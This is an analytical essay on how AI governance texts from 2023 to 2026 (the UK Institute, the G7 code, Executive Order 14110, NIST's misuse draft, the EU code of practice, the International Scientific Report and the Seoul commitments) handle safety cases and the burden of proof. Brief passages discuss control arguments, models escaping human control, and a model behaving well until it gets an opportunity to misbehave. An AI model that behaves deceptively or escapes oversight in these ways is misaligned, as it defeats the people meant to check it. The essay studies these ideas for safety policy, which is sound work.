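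The Institute was not a regulator, and the government said it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its evaluations were not a pass/fail test and would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'".

The government's refusal to call a system safe is compatible with safety cases, since offshore inspectors do not call a platform safe either. The government also had a scientific reason to refuse, having warned that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do or confirm that its safeguards work. An official label could weaken the burden of proof on developers, because a developer whose model caused harm could point to the state's approval.

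The refusal to take responsibility for release matters more, because offshore inspectors do decide whether a platform may run. Suppose the developer in the earlier example finds that its model breaks into four of twenty networks, and the Institute, with more time and better tools, gets it into seven. The developer might answer that seven is still below its threshold of ten, or that the Institute tested a version without the safeguards that customers will face. Either answer might be right, but the developer does not have to write it down, and nobody at the Institute has to decide whether it is good enough. The government hoped companies would act on the risks it identified, and it depended on their goodwill even for access to the models.

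So the Institute would supply evidence, while the company would make the argument and reach the verdict, and could do both in private. The founding paper touches on the argument only once, in its research plans, where the government proposed "characterising the claims that can be supported by those evaluations", which means working out what conclusions a test result justifies. It gave this task to the Institute's researchers and did not ask developers to do the same for their own models. From August 2024 the Institute pursued the question through research on safety cases.

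### Publishing results and reporting them

In two texts from 30 October 2023, just before the summit, governments asked for extensive information about AI models but did not ask companies to draw a conclusion from it. The G7 countries wanted companies to publish more, and the United States required them to report to the government.

The G7 countries wrote the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* under Japan's presidency as voluntary guidance, and it does not contain the term "safety case". Under the first of its eleven actions, which comes closest to asking for safety, developers should test their systems and reduce the risks, seeking to ensure that the systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". Under the third, they should publish a report on every significant new release, including the results of red-teaming done to evaluate a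 system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage".

A safety case would defend a claim such as fitness for release, but the G7 asked companies to publish the results, not their reasons for thinking the system was ready for release. The reports should also describe where a system is and is not appropriate to use, which partly supplies the "given application" in the British definition. They would be written for the public and the businesses that use the system. Each company would judge its own compliance, although the G7 governments promised to develop monitoring tools with international bodies such as the OECD.

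The code also states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This leaves the burden of proof with critics, since a company may go ahead until somebody establishes that the risk is substantial.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had legal force. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", large models with broad uses that could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons, help attackers break into computer systems, or escape human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The order's general principles included testing, understanding and reducing the risks of AI systems "before they are put to use", but this was an instruction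 to government agencies.

The duties on companies are in section 4.2, which GovInfo, the government's publications service, reproduces. Biden told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to require regular reports from developers. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company had to report:

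- its current and planned training, and how it protected the process from attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, and the measures it had taken "to meet safety objectives"

Until official red-teaming guidance existed, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

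A company could have met these duties by reporting that its model broke into fifteen of twenty networks and that it had since trained the model to refuse hacking requests. It did not have to claim that the refusals were reliable or that the remaining risk was acceptable. Officials who wanted to know whether the release was safe would have had to construct the argument themselves and guess at the company's reasons. Section 4.2 of the order also did not make them responsible for approving the release.

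Raw results have an advantage over a safety case. A company has a commercial interest in making its own argument persuasive and may leave out awkward results, while a fixed list of things to report gives it less room to choose. Asking for both would be best. The order's reporting duties lasted less than fifteen months, however. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a later order revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A further order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order.

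### The American draft on misuse

In Order 14110, Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write guidelines for developers. In July 2024 NIST's newly formed US AI Safety Institute issued a first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The draft came much closer to a safety case, though neither the guidelines nor their glossary uses the term, and no company had to follow them.

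NIST wanted developers to begin with "threat profiles", each naming a capability, the people who might abuse it and what they might do with it. One might describe a criminal gang that uses a model's skill at finding software flaws to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom. Before building the model, the developer would estimate how good it will be at finding flaws by comparing it with existing models. The developer would also decide how much of this risk is unacceptable, considering how much cheaper the model might make such an attack and how many more gangs could attempt one.

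Once the model exists, the developer tests it on a safe substitute for a real hospital, such as a copy of a hospital network. NIST asked the developer to document how the substitute relates to the real danger, including the possibility that the test is harder than a real attack, because a model that fails a very hard test might still succeed against a poorly defended hospital.

To "justify an assessment" that the gang probably could not misuse the model, the developer should check that a red team with adequate resources cannot do so either. NIST preferred outside experts with no reason to be lenient with the developer. The developer should compare the team's skills, time and money with the gang's, account for any differences, and state how long the result should hold, because attackers will keep learning new techniques.

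Finally, the developer considers each way of releasing the model, since a gang that can download the weights can remove safeguards that it could not remove if the model stayed on the company's servers. The developer should release the model only if the risk is within its limits, preferably with a margin of safety, and should document "the basis for determining that the risk of misuse was adequately managed".

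That last phrase is the closest NIST came to asking for a safety case, and a developer who followed the earlier steps would have the material for one. The claim would be that releasing this model in this way does not raise the risk of a ransom attack on a hospital beyond a stated limit. The red team and the tests would provide the evidence, and the notes on how realistic they were would provide much of the argument. NIST did not say how detailed the "basis" should be, so a developer might record only a sentence, far less than a safety engineer would want.

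NIST's main stated purpose for such documents was also narrower. They could "help demonstrate whether and how a practice was implemented", and could include evidence that the practice worked. A developer can show that it hired a good red team without showing that its model is safe to release.

The developer would set its own limits, weigh the benefits against them and make the decision. NIST wanted the developer to share information regularly with people independent of the project who could hold it to account, for example by publicly disclosing failings. These people could embarrass the developer but would have no power to stop it. The draft covered only deliberate misuse, so a developer could follow all of it without considering whether its model might cause an accident.

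NIST later published a second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, after comments from more than 70 experts. It invited further comments until 15 March 2025. The practices remained voluntary.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models and the large-scale harms they could cause, to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are separate tasks, and a code of practice explains how companies can carry them out. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees such models, wrote the Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 14 November 2024. The draft does not use the term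 "safety case".

In their drafting principles, the experts gave an example of how later drafts of the code might treat severe risks. The code could require a company either to reduce such a risk or to "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood of severe risk eventuating", which would put the burden of proof on the company.

The draft's actual measures rely on two documents. A company would write a safety framework for all its models and a Safety and Security Report for each one. The report would set out:

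- the results of the risk assessment, before and after the company added safeguards
- how well the safeguards worked
- enough detail about the methods for an independent expert to assess them
- the results of a review, by outsiders if the risks were severe enough

The report would "form the basis of any development and deployment decisions". Before putting a new model on the market, the company would send the AI Office the same version its managers used. This would let a regulator see what the company knew when it made its decisions. Neither the American order nor the NIST draft asked for this.

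However, the experts' explicit request for reasons oddly applied to models that met a company's conditions for withholding release. The company's framework would state these conditions. If a model met none of them, the company could release it based on its test results. If the model met one, the company would need something more, such as better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis, and its report would include any analysis it had used to "justify" the release. A model that met a condition therefore needed a justification more clearly than one that met none, even if the second had passed only because the tests were weak.

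The company would also state in its framework when a decision needed authorisation from outsiders such as the AI Office. The experts did not say when such authorisation should be required, so a company could perhaps have chosen never to require it. They were still asking for views on when independent assessment before release was appropriate and who was qualified to do it.

Two more drafts followed, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025. It makes judging whether risk is acceptable a separate commitment. According to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that publishes documents on the Act, companies that sign the code must specify criteria for accepting systemic risk, determine whether the model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. Safeguards must keep the risks acceptable throughout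 the model's life.

This is a change from reporting test results. A company that signs the code has to reach a conclusion about each model, using criteria it has stated, and cannot simply record that its tests found no warning signs. The company still writes the criteria and decides whether each model meets them, so a lenient company could accept more risk than a cautious one.

Elsewhere in the final code, a lack of evidence counts against the company. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods or better, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. They also need independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can go without one only if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if it demonstrates that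 its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption resembles the Ministry of Defence's argument that an AI system is no riskier than what it replaces.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2025. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) dates enforcement from 2026 for new models and 2027 for those already on the market. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore act against a model whose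 provider has judged the risk badly, but the provider does not need its acceptance before release, whereas an offshore operator needs the regulator's acceptance before running a platform.

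## The interim International Scientific Report, May 2024

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support an independent international report on what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Université de Montréal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. His team published the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), on 17 May 2024, four days before companies made their commitments at Seoul. It contains a paragraph on safety cases, a term that appears in neither the main Bletchley documents nor the G7 code.

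Seventy-five experts contributed to the report, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The writers had full discretion over the content. They summarised research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and left out political, legal and social measures, although they called these equally important. A disclaimer states that the text does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The report's paragraph on safety cases therefore describes a practice from other industries and is not a government request that AI companies adopt it.

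In his closing note, Bengio explains that the team excluded private-sector representatives from the writing to avoid conflicts of interest, and he invites companies to send evidence for the next edition.

### The paragraph on safety cases

The interim International Scientific Report covers safety cases in a paragraph of its chapter on technical ways to reduce risk, in a list of practices from safety engineering. Its definition starts like the British one and adds that the developer identifies hazards, models how they could lead to harm and evaluates the measures taken against them. The report says that developers of "aviation, medical devices, and defence software" have to make a safety case, which puts "the burden of proof on the developer" to show that the product stays within the regulator's maximum risk thresholds.

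The interim report says safety cases would be easier to make for AI systems with limited capabilities. It says they draw on the developer's technical knowledge, but the regulator or a suitable third party needs enough expertise to evaluate them. It also says they often leave out important risks, and that reviewers can make up for this by also reading a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is not safe.

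The interim International Scientific Report covers all five elements of a safety case in a paragraph of under 200 words, which none of the governments' own texts had done. The paragraph omits the part of the British definition that ties a safety case to a given use in a given environment, so a developer working from it alone might try to write a single safety case for a model in general.

A minister could easily have missed the paragraph on safety cases, because the term is not in the executive summary or the glossary, which does have entries for "model card" and "red-teaming". A passage on regulation mentions the car industry's comprehensive safety governance and cites a paper on automotive safety cases, but does not use the term. There the report warns that such governance often relies on widely accepted standards, which general-purpose AI did not have.

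### Where the burden of proof comes from

The interim report cites four works for its sentence on the burden of proof, and some support it better than others. The best support comes from a 2003 paper by Tim Kelly, the safety engineer whose work the Military Aviation Authority uses. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* describes how European regulators moved away from checking compliance with prescriptive codes. Responsibility shifted back to "developers and operators", who now had to present well-reasoned arguments that their systems achieve "acceptable levels of safety".

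The interim report mentions only developers. On an offshore platform the operator writes the safety case, and for military aircraft the commanders own it, because they know how people will use the system. If a bank builds a customer service assistant on a general-purpose model, the bank knows its customers and what the assistant can do with their accounts, while the model's developer knows how it trained and tested the model. Neither could write a good safety case without the other, and the report's paragraph does not explain how they would divide the work.

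The interim report also cites the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper by a British research institute on what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA approves drug and device companies' test protocols and evaluates whether their products are safe and effective. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, draws the same lesson from the FDA's review of new drugs, in which the manufacturer has to prove that its product is safe, so the public does not have to wait for somebody to find the harm.

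The FDA is therefore a good example of a burden of proof with a reviewer who can refuse. But an agency that approves the tests in advance does some of the work that a British regulator leaves to the company. British transport officials chose safety cases for self-driving vehicles partly to avoid specifying the tests.

Another of the four works is Raz and Hillson's 2005 review of risk management standards, which help an organisation manage its own risks. That subject is much broader than what a regulator requires a developer to prove, so the review looks like a weak source for this sentence.

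The last work, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), is the only one about safety cases for AI and appeared two months before the interim report. It defines a safety case as a rationale that deploying an AI system in a specific setting is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meaning that the estimated probability of one over a set period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. The paragraph's risk cases certainly come from this work, and the idea of a threshold may too.

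### Thresholds and British law

Some regulators set maximum levels of risk. The interim report gives the example of nuclear reactors, whose operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Clymer and colleagues reproduce a grid from aviation that combines five levels of likelihood with five levels of severity and marks some combinations as unacceptable.

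The British regimes that made safety cases well known mostly rely on qualitative goals. Peter Wilkinson regulated offshore oil and gas for the Health and Safety Executive from 1991 to 2001 and worked on its safety case regime. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he points out that regulators' goals are not all numerical. He describes the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act, to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", as a qualitative goal.

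The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a regulator set a limit of one in 10,000 per year on the chance that an AI model enables a ransom attack that closes a hospital, and a developer estimated the chance at one in 20,000. Under the fixed limit, the developer would not have to do anything more. Under the British standard, it would have to consider whether better monitoring could reduce the risk to a tenth of that level, and install it unless the cost were grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If a second developer estimated the chance at one in 5,000 and could not reasonably reduce it, it would fail the fixed limit, but a British inspector might accept its safety case.

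The paragraph is therefore right about some industries but wrong as a general description. The interim report does give a reason to favour thresholds, which is that in the nuclear industry a numerical limit lets "a publicly accountable body" define acceptable risk in a way that the public and outside experts can understand. This advantage is large for AI, because the British government's 2023 paper had left each company to decide what "unacceptable" meant. The disadvantage is that someone must be able to estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit.

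### Could anyone make a safety case for these models?

The interim International Scientific Report concludes that existing methods are "insufficient to prove that systems are safe". It also describes quantitative risk assessment for general-purpose AI as being at a very early stage, and says it is doubtful that some harms, such as bias and misinformation, could ever be quantified. Under the report's own definition of a safety case, these findings seem to rule out safety cases for general-purpose AI, because a developer who cannot estimate a risk cannot show that it is below a threshold.

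Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could assign a probability to each claim in its safety case and combine them. Suppose a criminal gang is certain to try to use a model to attack a hospital. The developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its tests missed the model's ability to help, and a 10% chance that its monitoring would then fail to catch the gang. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, twice the example limit of 0.1%. But the 2% is mostly a guess. If the real figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, the result could range from 0.05% to 1%, and nobody could tell whether the model was within the limit. The 10% may also be too low, because a developer that has underestimated its model has probably built its monitoring for a weaker one.

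The interim International Scientific Report says that uncertain estimates are still useful because they clarify the assumptions behind a judgement. In this example, a reviewer would know to spend most of their time on the tests.

The lack of proof is a smaller problem, since British inspectors do not expect proof from oil companies either. A bigger problem is the interim report's finding that no existing method can provide "strong assurances" against most of the harms associated with general-purpose AI. The report gives several reasons for this. Developers understand little about how their models work inside. Tests are spot checks, and a model may behave differently with other users or after it is modified. Outside auditors often lack the access they need.

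In May 2024, a developer could not have made a safety case for everything a model might do, but a narrower one was possible. The interim International Scientific Report describes a broad consensus that models at the time lacked the abilities needed for society to lose control of them. A developer could have used that consensus to build a reasonable safety case for loss of control, but not for scams, since the report describes fraud and fake content made with AI as relatively well documented.

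On biological weapons, the interim International Scientific Report found "no strong evidence" that the AI models of the time helped people obtain dangerous pathogens more easily than the internet did. It based this finding on the few studies available and added that future large-scale threats had "scarcely been assessed". This is a normal way to report science, but in a safety case those gaps would count against the developer, who would bear the burden of proof and need evidence that the model does not help.

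### Why less capable models are easier

The writers cite nothing for their remark that safety cases would be easier to make for less capable models. Clymer and colleagues explain why it should be true. They sort the arguments a developer could use into four categories, and illustrate them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is a baby. The model could not cause the harm even without any restrictions.
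- Control: the robber is in jail. The model might be able to cause the harm, but monitoring and other restrictions stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the robber does not steal. The model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- Deference: the head of the security company says the diamond is safe. A credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe.

Inability is the easiest to argue. In the hospital example, a red team would work out how a gang might use the model, then design safe substitute tasks, such as finding login flaws in a test system. The developer would train the model on human demonstrations of these tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and the model would still fail them.

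As with any capability test, the developer would have to argue that the testers brought out everything the model can do and that the gang could not do better. Clymer and colleagues add that researchers do not yet understand well when such training works, and that the model must not pick up the ability after release. They also want the developer to show a margin of safety, for example that the model fails even much easier versions of the tasks, because the red team will probably not find the best way to combine the model with other software.

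Clymer and colleagues rate this approach as strong and ready to use, but expect it to stop working as models improve. A model able to automate half of all mental work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, so its developer would have to rely on control or trustworthiness.

Trustworthiness is the harder of the two to argue, because users of a popular model will collectively try many more tricks than its testers did, and some inputs that make it misbehave may be so rare that the tests never include them. Clymer and colleagues think that arguments strong enough for advanced models will probably require fundamental research advances. One example is an argument that a model isn't just behaving well until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave.

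The interim report concludes that safety cases are "robust to scenarios of both slow and rapid progress". If progress is slow, developers can keep arguing that their models are unable to cause serious harm. If it is fast, that argument will fail and they will have to find another or hold the model back, so the requirement becomes stricter without anyone rewriting it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), published five months later, similarly calls safety cases "future-proof" because developers can use whatever methods suit a particular system.

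But the requirement becomes stricter only if somebody can reject a bad safety case. The interim report also conflates whether the format will remain usable as AI progresses rapidly with whether developers will be able to supply good safety cases. The format will remain usable, since anyone can ask for an argument about any system. According to Clymer and colleagues, whether developers can supply a good one depends on research nobody has done yet.

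The rule about capability has exceptions too. A model that can do little except design proteins may be more dangerous than a chatbot that can do many harmless things. The American executive order accounted for this by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

### What safety cases leave out

The paragraph's most serious criticism is that safety cases "often address only a subset of risks and threat models". It cites Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and a 2011 article by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT.

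The interim report seems to cite the wrong article. According to its abstract, *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* (2010) questions common assumptions about reliability, the causes of accidents, how engineers learn from them, and operator error, and safety cases are not among its topics. Clymer and colleagues make the same criticism but cite a later paper by Leveson, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which is probably the one the interim report's writers meant.

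According to Clymer and colleagues, Leveson objects that safety arguments often omit important considerations and that their evaluators may not notice. Part of the reason is confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and a reviewer sees only what the engineer thought of.

Sources disagree about the lesson of the Nimrod accident. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson writes that Haddon-Cave's review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. The review called the result a "culture of paper safety". In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) say the criticism was of poor safety case practices, which encouraged a "tick-box" approach.

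If Leveson's version is right, regulators should reconsider whether to ask for safety cases at all, but if the milder version is right, they should ask for better ones. Haddon-Cave's remedy supports the milder version. According to Clymer and colleagues, he proposed turning safety cases into "risk cases" so that evaluators would focus on how a system might fail.

One aircraft, the Nimrod, is not enough to show that safety cases "often" omit important risks. The Military Aviation Authority's complaint about evidence without an argument gives this claim some support in defence. The evidence from offshore oil is thin, but it points the other way. Wilkinson calls the Nimrod safety case "seriously flawed" and thinks Leveson relied on it too much. He also finds no source for her statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates.

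Wilkinson prefers a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards, and in some cases a company had never thought about its operations so rigorously before its safety case. It also found mixed views on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

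Wilkinson helped build the regime he was defending, but he concedes to Leveson that there have been few rigorous studies, that major accidents are rare, and that it is hard to prove a safety case prevented an accident. Sujan and colleagues also note the lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool for regulators. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

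It is therefore plausible that safety cases leave out important risks. Even their defenders accept the main reason for thinking so, but nobody knows how often it happens. AI developers may be more prone to such omissions than oil companies. The interim International Scientific Report says that the choice of who is "at the table" strongly influences which hazards assessors treat as important. The AI industry is also young, so it has few past accidents from which assessors could learn about the hazards they overlook.

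Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is a strong regulator. He writes that the British and Australian offshore regimes depend on rigorous challenge from the regulator, and criticises Leveson for paying too little attention to this. The interim report also states that the regulator needs technical expertise, but differs from Wilkinson on how much depends on it. An inspector who cannot follow the technical argument may judge a safety case by how well it is written. The report states that in May 2024 several governments were only beginning to build the capacity for technical evaluations and audits.

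### Risk cases

The interim report suggests the risk case as a remedy for omissions, following Clymer and colleagues' version of the idea. Haddon-Cave's risk case would have replaced the safety case. Clymer and colleagues use the name for a second document, written by a competent group of outside experts, which evaluators would read alongside the developer's safety case. They compare this to putting the AI system "on trial".

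In the hospital example, the developer would submit its argument that the model cannot help a gang shut down a hospital's network. The outside experts would then try to show that it can. They might connect the model to hacking software that the developer's red team had not considered, and report that it finds flaws it had missed. The developer could reply that a real hospital would detect such an attack, and the experts could test that claim. The evaluators would decide after reading both sides.

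This differs from the "countercases" that AISI wants developers to look for, because developers have a reason to stop early when they search for weaknesses in their own arguments, and the outside experts do not.

The paragraph covers risk cases in one sentence and omits most of what would make them work. Clymer and colleagues want several rounds of argument and discussion in person, modeled on the FDA's advisory committees, where outside experts vote formally and much of the discussion becomes public record. They also want regulators to fund red teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Without that funding, a few academics might have to prepare the risk case in their spare time, while the company has hundreds of engineers.

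Another obstacle is that, as the interim report says, companies often do not give independent auditors the direct access to models, or the information about data and methods, that a rigorous assessment needs. Without these, outside experts would have to base their risk case on the public version of the model, and the developer could answer almost any finding by citing facts the experts could not check. Even with full access, the experts might share the developer's blind spots, especially if they had trained in the same laboratories. The report's advice elsewhere to involve experts from several fields, and people from the communities that AI affects, would help with this.

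The paragraph also omits the need to keep a safety case up to date. This is surprising because John McDermid, one of the report's senior advisers, had written about it with Kelly. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes how new regulations, new evidence and design changes can all challenge a safety case during a system's life. Kelly and McDermid found that many engineers had difficulty keeping up with such changes.

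Under the interim report's description, a regulator could accept a safety case and never review it again. But AI models, and the ways of misusing them, change much faster than most aircraft. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors monitor each deployed system continuously, and that regulators revoke its certification immediately if new evidence invalidates the safety case. For example, users might find a way around the model's refusals a week after release.

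### The later editions

Bengio's team published the final version, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in January 2025. According to the government's page for the report, it involved 100 experts, up from 75, and still makes no policy recommendations. This time, industry leaders and civil society organisations reviewed the text, although the writers kept control of the content. Their review matters for safety cases because companies would have to write the cases and civil society groups might want to challenge them.

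Later in 2025 the team issued two shorter updates. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), published in November, is entirely about technical safeguards and risk management, whereas risk management was only part of one chapter in the May 2024 report. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback and, like the writers, did not endorse "any particular policy or regulatory approach". A summary of the science could therefore describe safety cases in any amount of detail without calling for them.

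The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) opens with a problem that safety cases are meant to help with, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI is improving rapidly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report also finds that some of the risks from the most capable systems are already causing documented harms. This will make it harder for developers to argue, as they once could, that their models are too weak to do damage.

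Requiring safety cases would address half of this dilemma, because developers would have to wait for any missing evidence and the public would not bear the risk in the meantime. The other half would remain, because a government that demanded safety cases before anybody knew how to write or review a good one might entrench the kind of ineffective measure that the interim report warns about.

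## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed at Seoul, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, four days after Bengio's team published its interim report, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments do not use the term "safety case". They do use "demonstrate", the central verb of Britain's offshore regulations, but the demonstration the companies promised was a published policy.

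Britain and South Korea co-hosted the summit. A UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The other companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish theirs.

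### What the companies have to demonstrate

AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens with a general promise by the companies to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, following the commitments. They will "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework" on severe risks.

Publishing a safety framework is an odd way to demonstrate an achievement, because the framework mostly concerns models that the company has not built yet. The Seoul companies only have to demonstrate that they have a policy with certain contents, whereas offshore operators have to demonstrate facts about a specific installation.

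The governments probably settled for a commitment to publish frameworks because anybody can check whether a company has done so, whereas few governments in 2024 had the expertise to judge an argument about a model's safety.

The companies also affirmed eight "current best practices", including red-teaming, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting a model's appropriate and inappropriate uses. None of the eight requires a company to reach a conclusion about whether its model is safe.

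### Paragraphs I to VIII

In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. An assessment should cover what the model can do, the context in which the company develops and deploys it, how well the safeguards work, and foreseeable misuse. This would supply much of the evidence for a safety case, and "context" is close to the "given environment" in the British definition. But a company can finish the assessment without claiming that the model is safe enough.

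Paragraph II comes closest to a claim in the safety case sense. Each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduces them. The October 2023 paper had already recommended thresholds. A footnote adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so an outsider could in principle show that a company was wrong. The company must also explain how it chose each threshold and give examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. This is the only one of the eight paragraphs that clearly commits the companies to giving the public their reasons, and it covers their reasons for the thresholds, not for releasing a model.

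In paragraph III, companies promise to "articulate" how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds. This covers the general part of an argument that a model is safe. A company might explain that refusals and monitoring protect against hackers, but it would need separate evidence that they protect well enough on its latest model.

Paragraph IV comes closest to putting the burden of proof on the developer. If a model reaches a threshold, the company will continue to develop and deploy it "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguards can achieve this, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all. A company that has not assessed the residual risk may not go ahead, so missing evidence counts against the company, as it does in a safety case.

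The rule has two weaknesses. First, as with the thresholds in the October 2023 paper, it applies only once the company's own tests show that a model has reached a threshold, so poor tests can keep it from ever applying. Second, "they" refers to the company that built the model and wants to sell it, so that company assesses the residual risk and decides whether the result is good enough. An offshore operator also assesses its own platform, but then has to convince an inspector.

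Paragraph IV is also harder to apply than it looks, because the footnote lets companies define thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by safeguards or by how the model is released. Suppose a company sets its threshold at breaking into ten of twenty test networks, and its new model breaks into twelve. The company then trains the model to refuse hacking requests. The model still has the underlying ability, so it is unclear in what sense the risk is now "below" ten networks. The company could repeat the test with the refusals switched on and report that the model now breaks into four, but this counts only if someone can show that criminals could not get around the refusals. A company that measures ability and promises to limit risk therefore needs an argument connecting the two, and paragraph IV does not require it to share that argument.

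Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in better assessments and safeguards, and to monitor whether existing safeguards are still adequate. This resembles the upkeep that a safety case needs, although companies only have to update their measures. Paragraph VI commits them to follow these commitments and to give named roles the responsibility and resources for doing so. Good internal governance can serve as evidence in a safety case, but it is not independent review.

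Paragraph VII commits companies to be publicly transparent about how they implement the first six paragraphs, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share the more sensitive details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. The British government did most to bring about the commitments, but none of the 16 companies had its headquarters in Britain (Google DeepMind is in London but belongs to Google). British officials would therefore see the details only if a company chose to treat them as trusted actors.

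In paragraph VIII, each company promises to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to the framework. A company that involves none of them can therefore comply by saying so.

### A company that keeps every promise

Suppose the company in the hacking example publishes a framework with its threshold of ten networks. When its new model breaks into twelve, it adds the refusals and starts monitoring customers' accounts for signs of hacking. Its red team then spends three weeks attacking the protected model, which breaks into four networks. A vice-president reads a one-page summary, decides that the remaining risk is below the threshold and approves the release.

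| Paragraph | What the company does | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| I | Tests the model before release, with and without safeguards | The scores it chooses to publish |
| II | Sets the threshold after meeting officials from its home government | The threshold and the reasons for it |
| III | Lists refusals and account monitoring as its measures against hackers | The list |
| IV | The vice-president judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold | The rule that somebody must make this judgement |
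| V | Pays a team to design harder tests | Perhaps a research paper |
| VI | Makes the vice-president responsible for the framework | A job title |
| VII | Publishes a model card, leaves out sensitive details and briefs its home government on them | The model card |
| VIII | States that an outside firm tested the model but did not review the decision | The statement |

The company has kept its promises, but nobody outside it has seen an argument that the model is safe to release. This matters because the decision to release it had obvious weak points. The red team had three weeks to test the model, but criminals can look for weaknesses for as long as it is on sale. If the monitoring looks for accounts that send a lot of suspicious requests, a gang could spread its requests over hundreds of accounts. The vice-president may have had good answers to both objections, or may not have thought of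 them.

A competitor with the same test results might write a 40-page safety case that deals with the slow attacker and the hundreds of accounts, send it to outside experts, and delay the release for a month to fix a problem they find. It would have done much more than the first company, but its standing under the commitments would be no better.

A more careless company could have done less than either by testing the model for one day with no special tools. It might then have got into only six networks and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Paragraph IV would not have applied, and the company could have released the model without safeguards against hacking. An outsider could complain that the assessment under paragraph I was inadequate, but would first have to find out how short it was.

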